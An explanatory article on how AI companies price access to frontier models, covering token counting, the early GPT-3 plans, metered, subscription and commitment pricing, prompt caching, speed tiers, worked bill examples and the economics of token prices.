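# How access to frontier AI models is priced: pay-per-token, free tiers and subscriptions

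## What developers buy, and the billing pattern taken from cloud computing

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them, run them in data centres and sell access to them over the internet. A software developer who wants to use one in a product usually doesn't get a copy of it. Instead, the developer's program sends text to the provider, receives the model's reply, and the provider bills the developer. Providers mainly price access in three ways: charging for the amount of text processed, giving away a limited amount, or charging a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. Large buyers may also commit to spending a minimum amount. Under each arrangement, someone loses money when a forecast is wrong, but it is not always the same party.

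### A request and its tokens

Programs send requests to each other through an application programming interface (API), which fixes the form a request must take. In 2020, OpenAI announced its first API for language models and described it as a "text in, text out" interface. The developer sends a prompt and the model returns a continuation of it.

A basic request today is hardly more complicated. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a program names a model (Claude Opus 5.5), caps the length of the reply and sends the message "Hello, Claude". The model replies "Hello!", and the response includes a usage record of 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. The provider multiplies these counts by its rates to calculate the bill.

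Models read and write text in tokens, which are often fragments of words. Tiktoken is OpenAI's tool for splitting text into tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is grouped with the word after it. For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens.

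By that rule "Hello, Claude" should come to three or four tokens, but Anthropic counted 12. The extra tokens presumably come from message formatting; OpenAI's guide, at least, counts the markers that separate messages as part of the input. The count also depends on the model, because each family of models has its own scheme for dividing text into tokens. "2 + 2 = 4" takes five tokens in the scheme OpenAI used for GPT-3 and seven in the one it used for GPT-4o, while a Japanese birthday greeting falls from 14 tokens to eight. Unlike a litre, a token is defined by the seller, who can define it differently for the next model.

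Conversations use more tokens than they seem to. By default, Anthropic's API does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the program must resend the whole history with every new message. Suppose a user asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets ten answers of 200 tokens each. The user has written 1,000 tokens, but the developer has sent 14,500, because each request includes all the earlier exchanges. Prompt caching offsets part of the cost, since the provider can reuse text it has already processed and charge less for it.

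### Why rent a model

Developers cannot run most frontier models themselves because the providers do not release the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model. Sales would help pay for research. The models were so large, and took so much expertise to run, that few companies except larger ones could have used them anyway. An API also let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the technology, which it could not do once copies were in circulation.

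The second reason can be quantified. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights at two bytes each, or 350 gigabytes, which had to fit into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run such models. TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* (2020) estimated that this took at least 11 of Nvidia's V100 chips, at about $9,000 each, and put the hardware at $100,000 to $150,000 before electricity, cooling and backup. Renting a comparable cloud server would have cost at least $87,000 a year. These are rough estimates, and OpenAI, with Microsoft as its partner, may well have paid less. But a small developer would have had to pay the full amount however little it used the model.

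### Metered computing before AI

Web developers had faced the same problem with ordinary servers, and Amazon had offered a solution in 2006. Its storage service, S3, cost $0.15 per gigabyte a month and, according to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage*, had no minimum fee. *Paying For Web Services*, a blog post from the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), compared the arrangement to household water, electricity and gas, and assured developers that they needed no meeting, negotiation or custom contract. In August, Amazon introduced EC2, which rented out computers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* offered a virtual machine with a 1.7 GHz processor for 10 cents an hour, and as many machines as a customer needed.

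A small company could run a job that needed one machine for 100 hours for $10, or keep the machine on all year for $876. If the product failed, the company could switch the machine off and owe nothing more. This replaced an upfront purchase, made before anyone knew whether customers would come, with a running cost that rose and fell with use. AWS (2006) presented this as a change in "the economics of computing", which was a largely fair description.

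A company that owns its servers can buy too many and waste money, or too few and turn customers away. *Above the Clouds*, a 2009 report by computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that cloud computing shifts both risks to the provider. The provider can take them on because it serves very many customers whose busy hours do not all coincide, so capacity one customer leaves idle can serve another. Engineers call this statistical multiplexing, and it makes total demand far easier to predict than any one customer's demand.

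In 2009 Amazon began offering discounts to customers who reserved machines for a year or more. In return for the discount, these customers took back some of the risk, since they had to pay for the capacity even if they didn't use it. In 2010 Amazon also began giving new customers a free allowance. Companies now sell access to AI models in much the same way. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*, which covers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, lists pay-as-you-go tokens alongside reserved capacity that customers book by the month or the year.

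The cost of a prompt is harder to predict than the cost of renting a cloud machine for an hour, because the customer does not know how long the answer will be.

### OpenAI's first price plans

OpenAI opened its API in the summer of 2020 as a free private beta, and in early September testers learned that they would have to pay from October 1. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, made the pricing details public by posting them on Reddit, where The Next Web (*OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*) and other outlets picked them up. OpenAI then confirmed the date and the names of the four plans in a statement to Tech Monitor (2020), though it called the pricing a demonstration and said it would keep evaluating it.

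| Plan | Monthly fee | Monthly allotment | Each further 1,000 tokens | Fee per million tokens within the allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | none | 100,000 tokens or a three-month trial, whichever ran out first | not offered | none |
| Create | $100 | 2 million tokens | $0.08 | $50 |
| Build | $400 | 10 million tokens | $0.06 | $40 |
| Scale | by negotiation | by negotiation | by negotiation | by negotiation |

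These plans resembled a mobile phone contract more than EC2. Tokens beyond the allotment cost 60 per cent more than those inside it on Create, and 50 per cent more on Build. A customer on Create who used only half a million tokens paid $200 per million. Build became cheaper than Create above 5.75 million tokens a month, so developers had to estimate their usage fairly well to choose correctly. Both plans cost far less than a private server. Five million tokens a month on Create came to $340, or about $4,000 a year, compared with TechTalks' figure of $87,000 for the server.

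Developers who had already built something popular saw it differently. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a free website that wrote short philosophical texts on any subject a visitor typed in. Synced's *Is OpenAI's GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) reported Ayfer's estimate, from a Reddit post, that the site had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks and would cost at least $4,000 a month. At about the same time, Ayfer told Tech Monitor that the bill for usage so far was close to $18,000, more than four times as much. At the published rates for the Build plan, 400 million tokens would have cost $23,800: $400 for the first 10 million and $23,400 for the rest. A customer of that size would probably have negotiated, and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology remarked at the time that OpenAI seemed willing to make deals.

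PhilosopherAI prepared to charge visitors. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, began charging $10 a month for its GPT-3 version. Some non-profit and scientific projects announced they would close. Matt Shumer, whose start-up OthersideAI was building writing tools, told TechTalks that the prices suited its business.

OpenAI later dropped the monthly allotments. By the spring of 2021 developers were quoting a rate per 1,000 tokens for each of four GPT-3 models, and when OpenAI ended its waiting list that November, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) described the service as "priced based on usage". Davinci, the strongest of the four, cost 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, or $60 per million. The API was still free to its testers when it launched in June 2020, and when charges began, $60 per million was the price of extra tokens on the Build plan. Some histories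 of AI prices, such as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), mistakenly date the $60 price to the launch.

By 2023, AI companies had adopted the cloud providers' practice of charging developers for what they use. *Language models*, OpenAI's price list from around the time of GPT-4's launch, offered $5 of starting credit, and the terms after that were "pay only for the resources you use". GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. OpenAI still priced input and output separately in October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026).

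### The four arrangements

Under *pay-per-token* pricing, customers pay only for the tokens they use, at the rates on the provider's published list (the rate card). The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge developers this way.

A *free tier* gives continuing access at no charge, unlike starting credit, which runs out. The provider limits its costs through quotas, a narrower choice of models or terms on the use of customers' data.

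A *subscription* is a fixed monthly fee for use up to limits that the provider sets. Anthropic's plans ran from $20 to $200 a month in March 2026, and the more expensive ones allowed more use of the same family of models.

A *commitment* is a contract to spend at least a set amount over a period, usually in return for lower rates. The buyer signs before knowing how much it will need. In *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services*, Bergemann and Wang (2025) treat the discount as something buyers who expect heavy use get in exchange for larger fixed payments.

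### Four parts of adoption risk

A developer who builds on somebody else's model, and a provider who takes that developer on, both act on guesses about usage, cost, price and capacity. Adoption risk is the possible loss to either of them when a guess is wrong. For metered use, three of its four parts correspond to the three terms of a simple product:

monthly cost = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

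A tool that answers 10,000 customer questions a month, using 2,000 tokens for each, costs $100 a month at a single rate of $5 per million tokens.

*Volume risk* is the chance that usage differs from the forecast. If twice as many customers write in, the cost of the tool doubles to $200. If usage falls short, a metered customer loses nothing, but one who has paid for an allotment or signed a commitment pays for more than they use. The provider has idle chips when volume is low, and under a flat fee it earns nothing extra for the additional tokens it serves when volume is high.

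*Bill risk* is the chance that a task takes more tokens than expected. OpenAI's guide warns that counting the input tokens does not predict the length of the output, and that a model with a lower price per token may not cost less for the whole job. The customer also pays for any reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working out its answer but which don't appear in it. If each answer in the example needs 6,000 tokens, the monthly cost triples. If the number of questions also doubles, the cost reaches $600, because the two underestimates multiply.

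*Price risk* is the chance that rates or quotas change after the developer has built on them. PhilosopherAI faced the harshest form of this risk when its free access became paid, and the site's popularity determined the size of the bill. Many changes since then have favoured developers. OpenAI cut the price of Davinci from 6 cents to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens in September 2022, and Angela's *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* attributed the cut to models that had become cheaper to run. In July 2026 it lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, by roughly 80 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), and left the price of the top version unchanged. Price cuts are welcome to metered customers, but less so to customers who have locked in last year's rate or providers that planned their revenue around the old price.

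*Capacity risk* is the chance that the provider refuses or slows requests. The product above leaves it out, since a failed request may add nothing to the token bill but still lose the developer many customers. Capacity is where selling models differs most from Amazon's original offer of as many machines as a customer needed. Even in 2023, OpenAI gave each new customer a spending limit and raised it only as the customer built a track record. *Create a Message*, the reference page for Anthropic's API, describes a setting that lets a request use priority capacity "if available".

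## How a pay-per-token bill is worked out

Under pay-per-token pricing, the provider sorts the tokens in each request into four kinds and multiplies each count by its own rate. Fresh input is text the model reads from scratch. A cache write is input that the provider processes and also stores for reuse, and a cache read is input it takes back out of that store. The fourth kind is output. Some extras, such as web searches, carry fees of their own. For one request:

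token charge = (fresh input × input rate) + (cache writes × write rate) + (cache reads × read rate) + (output × output rate)

bill = token charge × multipliers + tool fees + running-time fees

The multipliers raise or lower all four token rates together, for instance when a customer pays double for a faster answer. The monthly bill is the sum of the charges for all requests that month.

One sample usage record in Anthropic's *Pricing* covers a request that used all four kinds of token and one web search. At the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, the model one step below Anthropic's strongest on general sale, it comes to about 17 cents:

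| Item | Count | Rate | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 105 tokens | $4 per million | $0.0004 |
| Cache write | 7,345 tokens | $5 per million | $0.0367 |
| Cache read | 7,123 tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.0014 |
| Output | 6,039 tokens | $20 per million | $0.1208 |
| Web search | 1 | $10 per thousand | $0.0100 |
| Total | | | $0.1693 |

Output made up 29 per cent of the tokens and 71 per cent of the cost. Anthropic multiplies the token charge by 1.1 when a customer asks for processing only inside the United States, which would have brought the total to 18.5 cents. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace see a single line on their cloud invoice, in "Claude Consumption Units" of one cent each, instead of this breakdown.

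### Why output costs more than input

A model can process thousands of prompt tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again for the next, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs. In each run, the chip has to fetch the model's billions of weights from memory. Providers use the hardware more efficiently by generating answers for many customers at once, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each of them. Even so, an output token occupies the hardware for much longer than an input token.

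That explains why output costs more than input, but not why it costs exactly five times as much on GPT-6.2 Astra, every Claude model and every Gemini 4 model. The ratio has varied. GPT-4 started at two to one, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-4.1 at four to one and GPT-5 at eight to one. The companies presumably consider each other's prices as well as their own hardware costs when they set the ratio.

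Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so a long answer costs more than a long prompt. On Opus 5.5, summarising a 10,000-token report in 300 tokens costs 4.6 cents, most of it for input. Writing a 10,000-token report from a 300-token brief costs 20 cents. Reasoning tokens are also billed as output.

### Current rates

The table compares the prices of a top model and a cheap one from each company, in dollars per million tokens. The rates are from late November 2026, except Gemini 4 Carbon's, which took effect on December 1.

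| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache write (shortest storage offered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $10.00 for 30 minutes |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.125 for 30 minutes |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 for 5 minutes |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.125 for 5 minutes |
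| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | none listed |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $0.03 | none; hourly storage fee |

The Astra rates are from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the price list for the generation it launched on November 17. The Luna rates are from OpenAI's September price list, and the half-price Luna rates in the November list are consistent with them. Carbon and Argon are the two models at the top price in the Gemini 4 range, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

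OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheapest models have the same input and output prices as each other, and so do their top models, which cost 80 times as much. Google's top model costs half as much as theirs, but its Flash-Lite costs three times as much as Luna or Haiku for input and five times as much for output. Astra and Fable have the same input and output prices, but their cache prices differ, which matters a good deal in long conversations.

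### Paying to wait, paying to hurry

A customer can buy the same tokens from the same model at several prices, depending on how soon the answer has to arrive. For GPT-6.2 Astra the steps are:

| Service | Price against standard | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | half | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Background, 8-hour window | 40% less | $4.80 | $24.00 |
| Background, 2-hour window | 30% less | $5.60 | $28.00 |
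| Standard | | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Fast | double | $16.00 | $80.00 |
| Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | triple | $24.00 | $120.00 |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | six times | $48.00 | $240.00 |

In batch processing, the developer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. Anthropic and Google charge half price for it. The discount makes sense for a company whose chips cost nearly as much idle as busy. It needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the working day, so some sit idle at quieter times. Any batch job that brings in more than the cost of the extra electricity and wear is then worth having, as long as the provider can choose when to run it.

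OpenAI and Google also sell a half-price service called Flex, for requests that are sent one at a time but don't need a quick answer. OpenAI is phasing out its version and will not add it to new models. The two background windows, launched the day GPT-6.2 came out, look like the replacement. They offer a smaller discount than Flex but come with a stated deadline.

Some providers charge more for faster responses. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. Google Cloud's equivalent, Priority, costs 1.8 times the standard price, so Gemini 4 Carbon comes to $7.20 for input and $36 for output. Speed costs the provider money, since a chip that serves fewer customers at once answers each of them sooner but produces fewer tokens in total. Price lists don't show how much of the doubling covers that cost and how much reflects what people in a hurry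 will pay. OpenAI plans to raise the price of Ultrafast from three to six times the standard price, which suggests that it either set the first price to attract customers or expects to run short of capacity.

### Caching

While reading a prompt, a model computes a set of intermediate numbers for every token and uses them when it writes the answer. Prompt caching stores these numbers so the provider can reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, so a program that puts the current time at the top of each prompt gets no benefit from caching. Developers therefore put fixed instructions and documents first and anything that changes last.

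Reusing a cached prompt saves a great deal of computation. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, running on a laptop graphics chip. A request with a 65,536-token prompt took 48.1 seconds without the cache and 0.21 seconds with the prompt cached, which is more than 200 times faster. Cached requests took almost the same time however long the prompt was. The figures would differ for a frontier model in a data centre, but the pattern should be similar.

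Customers get part of this saving. A cache read costs 5 per cent of the input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5, 2.5 per cent on Fable 5.2 and 10 per cent on most older Claude models. The provider must keep the numbers in memory between requests, and it recovers some of that cost by charging extra to write them. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

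Caching saves money only if the text is reused often enough to cover the surcharge for the cache write. On Opus 5.5, a five-minute write and one read together cost 1.30 times the input price, compared with 2 times for sending the text twice without caching, so one reuse is enough. A one-hour write and one read cost 2.05 times the input price, slightly more than not caching, so it takes a second read to save money. If the text isn't reused before the cache expires, the developer loses the surcharge.

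Google has charged for storage by the hour instead. In August 2026, storing a million cached tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $4.50 an hour, according to Google, while input cost $2 per million tokens and cache reads cost 20 cents per million. Storing a 20,000-token manual for an eight-hour working day therefore cost 72 cents. Reading the manual from the cache saved 3.6 cents per question, so caching paid for itself only if at least 20 questions came in that day. From January 12, 2027, Google plans to charge for cache writes, as its rivals do. The charge will be 1.25 times the input price on Neon and Hydrogen, two less expensive Gemini 4 models.

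### Long prompts

Some models cost more per token once the prompt passes a certain length. On Claude Haiku 5.5, every rate is five times higher for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's other current models have no such surcharge, so a 900,000-token request to Opus 5.5 is billed at the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, that model's input and cache rates double above 272,000 tokens, and output costs one and a half times as much. Google Cloud doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens but lists no separate long-prompt rates for Gemini 4.

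The higher rate applies to the whole request, including the part below the threshold. A prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra, with a 1,000-token answer, costs $2.22. With one more token in the prompt, it costs $4.41. Cached text also counts towards the length, so a long conversation with Haiku can get five times more expensive from one message to the next, even though hardly any new text has been sent.

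Long prompts take up memory on the chips for as long as the answer is being written, leaving room for fewer other customers. But the provider's cost doesn't jump at a particular token. In Lu and colleagues' measurements, which stopped at 65,536 tokens, it rose almost in a straight line with length. The step in price is a commercial decision that lets a provider advertise a low rate for ordinary requests and recover more from the few customers who send whole archives. On Haiku, it also encourages customers to use Anthropic's cheapest model for the short, simple jobs it is sold for.

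### Location

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge 10 per cent more on their recent models to keep a customer's data in one region, which customers often need for legal reasons. OpenAI applies the surcharge to models released since March 5, 2026, and also to its FedRAMP service, which meets a security standard for US government work. Anthropic applies it to US-only processing, and Google applies it to any region other than "global".

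The reason is probably that a provider that can send a request anywhere in the world can use chips in places where it is night and demand is low, while a request tied to one region has to compete with daytime demand there. Cloud computing worked for the same reason.

### Tools and running time

Models can use outside services while they work, and the provider charges for some of these separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the price of the tokens in the search results. Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month, but does not charge for the retrieved text. The model can run several searches for a single question, and Google bills each one, so the developer cannot fix the number of billed searches in advance.

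The retrieved text often costs more than the search. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which costs one cent on Opus 5.5, the same as one search. A research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, which costs 50 cents. Anthropic doesn't charge extra for its page-fetching tool, but the paper stays in the conversation, so the developer pays another 2.5 cents for it on every later turn, or 50 cents without caching.

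Making tools available to a model adds tokens to every request, even if the model doesn't use them. The definitions that let Claude operate a web browser, for example, take up about 6,600 tokens.

Running time is the last item in the formula. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for Managed Agents, a service in which it runs the program around the model as well as the model itself. It bills only for the time the agent is working, not the time it spends waiting for the user. OpenAI rents out a small virtual computer, where a model can run code, for 3 cents per 20-minute session, and a much larger one for $1.92.

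These fees are small next to the token charges. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, of which 8 cents is for running time. Anthropic calculates that the total drops to 43 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens are read from the cache. That figure leaves out the cost of writing those tokens to the cache, which could be as much as 20 cents, more than the 15 cents saved.

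### A conversation of 30 turns

Suppose a company runs an assistant on Opus 5.5 for its engineers. Every conversation begins with a 20,000-token prefix of instructions and reference documents. In each turn, the engineer's question and the material the program looks up add 1,500 tokens of input, and the model writes a 500-token answer. The program resends the whole conversation each turn.

The first request contains 21,500 input tokens. Each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before because it adds the last answer and the new question, so the 30th contains 79,500. The average is 50,500, which makes a total of 1,515,000 input tokens over the 30 requests. Only 65,000 of these are new input, and the rest are repeated from earlier in the conversation.

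Without caching, the 1,515,000 input tokens cost $6.06 at $4 per million. The 30 answers total 15,000 tokens, which cost $0.30 at $20 per million, bringing the conversation to $6.36.

With caching, the company pays the write rate the first time a piece of text goes in and the read rate whenever it comes back:

| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request, written to the cache | 21,500 | $5.00 | $0.1075 |
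| New text in the 29 later requests, written | 58,000 | $5.00 | $0.2900 |
| Earlier text, read back | 1,435,500 | $0.20 | $0.2871 |
| Output | 15,000 | $20.00 | $0.3000 |
| Total | | | $0.9846 |

The conversation now costs 98 cents, 85 per cent less than before. Output makes up almost a third of the bill, up from a twentieth.

These figures assume that the engineer never pauses for more than five minutes, after which the cached text expires. If the engineer takes a longer break before the 16th question, the provider has to process 49,500 tokens again and charges $5 per million for them instead of 20 cents, which adds 24 cents to the bill. Using the one-hour cache for the whole conversation would also add 24 cents, so it's worth using if the company expects more than one such break. If every gap were longer than five minutes, the five-minute cache would raise the bill to $7.88, more than with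 no caching.

Input and output rates alone don't determine what a conversation costs. If the token counts stayed the same, this conversation would cost $1.68 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.97 on GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two have the same input and output prices. The difference comes entirely from cache reads, which cost twice as much on Astra. OpenAI's cache lasts 30 minutes, though, so a shorter break would add nothing to the bill there. The same conversation would cost about 3 cents on Haiku 5.5.

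### A proposal to charge by age

In the cached conversation the company still pays for the opening 20,000 tokens at every turn, and it would go on paying for as long as the conversation lasted. Lu and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that the price of retained text should fall as it gets older. In their simplest version, a piece of text that has been in the conversation for *a* turns costs

price = *P* × *r*^*a*

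where *P* is a base price and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. The text costs *P* the first time it comes back, *P* × *r* the next time, and so on. However long the conversation, the total paid for keeping one token can never exceed *P* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose *P* is Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens and *r* is one half. A token then costs $4 per million the first time it returns as input, $2 the second time and $1 the third, and the total never exceeds $8 per million. The current cache rate is 20 cents per million each time with no ceiling, so the total passes $8 after 40 turns. The 30-turn conversation in the example costs $1.17 under the proposal and 98 cents with caching. The two methods cost the same at about 53 turns, and at 100 turns the proposal costs $3.41 and caching $4.46.

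This tariff works rather like insurance against very long conversations, which most customers would pay for and a few would need. In the paper's simulation, the charge at which the most expensive 1 per cent of sessions began was 31 to 42 per cent lower, while the median session cost more. Other tariffs that raised the same revenue, but did not depend on the age of the text, cut the highest bills by about as much.

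The case for charging less for older text is weak, and the paper's own experiments are evidence against it. If older text is worth less, removing it should do less harm. Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 legal contracts by removing or moving the passage that answered a question, then asking the model that question. Replacing the passage with irrelevant text of the same length lowered the quality score by 0.222, about four times the largest effect of moving it. A formula in which value falls steadily with distance predicted quality less well than one based only on whether the text was relevant. In simulated records of an AI agent at work, deleting any single early observation cut the success rate from 100 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

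The paper accepts this but defends using age on practical grounds, because a billing system can check how old a piece of text is but can't judge its relevance without examining what the customer wrote. It also argues that charging by age could help customers change provider. A developer who moves a long conversation elsewhere has to pay the full input price for all of it, since the new provider has none of it cached. A charge based on age could move with the conversation, but only if providers agreed on a way to verify how old each part was. The new provider would also bear the full cost of processing the whole history while collecting only the reduced price. No current API supports any of this.

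### Who carries the risk

If the assistant in the example never finds users, the company owes Anthropic nothing, and Anthropic bears the loss on any idle chips. If the assistant succeeds, the company bears the risk of a large bill, because Anthropic charges for every token. At about 98 cents a conversation, 1,000 conversations a month cost about $985, and 20,000 cost about $19,700. A programming mistake that breaks the cache would raise the bill for the same 20,000 conversations to $127,200.

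A developer's bill can also rise because the rates change. Google told customers on November 10 that the price of Gemini 4 Carbon would double on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026). The old price had been introductory from the start, but anyone who had based a budget on it had three weeks to revise it. Google normally charges only for requests that succeed, but since November 13 it has also charged for Gemini 4 answers that exceed 32,000 tokens and then time out, if the tokens can still be retrieved.

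A developer can reduce the bill by limiting the length of answers, processing non-urgent work in batches, or sending easy questions to a cheaper model. None of these measures caps the monthly total. If the developer charges its own customers a flat fee, or nothing, each extra conversation adds costs but no revenue.

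## What sets the level of token prices

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. Part of that pays for the chips and electricity used to produce them, and the rest goes towards research, salaries and profit. Providers don't publish the split, but Anthropic's filing to sell shares gives totals for the whole company, and economists have tracked prices and usage on a large reseller. Together, these sources are enough to estimate roughly how far prices exceed costs.

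### Training, serving and idle machines

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). The provider spends this before selling any tokens and can't recover any of it by selling fewer, so economists call it a sunk cost. Once the model exists, the provider gains from selling any token for more than it costs to produce, however expensive the training was.

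Producing a token mostly takes chip time. The provider pays for a server by the hour, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the server produces per hour. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) lists batching (writing answers for many customers at once) and memory management among the limits on this output.

Suppose a server costs $40 an hour (the numbers here are invented). Serving one customer at 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $222 per million. Serving 60 customers at once, each at 40 tokens a second, it produces 8.6 million tokens an hour, at $4.63 per million. If only 30 customers are using it at night, at the same speed each, the cost doubles to $9.26 per million. A company running a large model only for its own staff can seldom match a provider's costs because it usually has fewer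 people using the model at once.

The marginal cost, the cost of serving one more token, varies even more. While the server has room, another answer costs little more than the electricity. When the server is full, the provider has to start another server or make users wait. A provider that always charged the marginal cost of a half-empty server would never recover the $40 an hour, let alone the cost of training.

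How far above marginal cost a company can set its price depends on how customers react. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use a version of the standard rule for the most profitable price:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

Margin makes up half the price when elasticity is 2 and 80 per cent when it is 1.25. The rule does not apply when elasticity is 1 or less, because a company whose customers reacted so weakly to price could always earn more by charging more.

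### Anthropic's revenue and serving costs

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion, or just under 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, on serving tokens to customers. About 80 per cent of the revenue came from business customers who pay by usage.

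The ratio must have been much higher a year earlier, because revenue grew by 1,300 per cent over the year and the cost of serving by only 135 per cent. These growth rates imply that Anthropic spent about $1 billion on serving in the first half of 2025 and earned about $1.2 billion, so serving took nearly 90 cents of each dollar of revenue. Cheaper serving and machines running closer to capacity probably explain part of the change, and customers moving to more expensive models may explain some of it too, but company-wide totals don't show how much each contributed.

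The 2026 figures show that Anthropic was not, overall, selling tokens for less than it cost to serve them, but they don't give the margin on any particular token. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5, priced at $20, did not necessarily cost 15 per cent of that, or $3, to produce. The total combines output at $20 with cache reads at 20 cents, and metered customers with subscribers on a flat fee. It is also a six-month average, so it is a poor guide to the cost of serving one more token at a busy or quiet time.

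Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and for developing future models. Together with serving, that comes to $12.1 billion, or 74 cents of each dollar of revenue, before salaries. Had it charged only what serving cost, the same usage would have brought in $2.4 billion and left nothing for research. (Anthropic also says that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Neither of these totals gives that figure, so the company must be using a different period or a different definition of the cost.)

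Training is a sunk cost for each model, but a provider has to keep paying to train new ones or it will soon be selling an outdated model. Zhang and colleagues followed model versions sold through OpenRouter, a reseller. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less in dollars than at the start, because the market was growing so fast. But a frontier version's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share.

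### The price of a given capability

The best-known study of how token prices have changed is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses prices and token counts listed on OpenRouter's website, collected from July 2023 onwards, and daily firm-by-firm records from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, at each provider's own price plus a fee of about 5 per cent. Two of the four economists who wrote the study work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

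The economists compared models using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills. They looked for the cheapest model at each score on each date. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens, a thousandth of which is 3 cents.

A shorter version, without Peng as a co-author and using only the OpenRouter data, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026. Its abstract, which the journal's managing editor posted in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, also reports the thousandfold fall. The article's explanation, quoted in a German blog post, asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, is that creators can now reach the same score with a smaller model, which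 needs less computation for each answer. Better chips and serving software have also made any given model cheaper to run, and competition pushes prices down.

Other measurements show a slower fall. Zhang and colleagues, whose data run to October 2026, estimated that the price of a given capability drops by 71 per cent a year, which is a twelvefold fall over two years, far short of a thousandfold. The difference comes largely from the method. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score, even if few people used it. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the models that customers used, and adjusted for capability, speed and maximum prompt length. Du found a fall of about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with the price of economy models halving every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. A developer budgeting for token use would do better to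 rely on the slower estimates.

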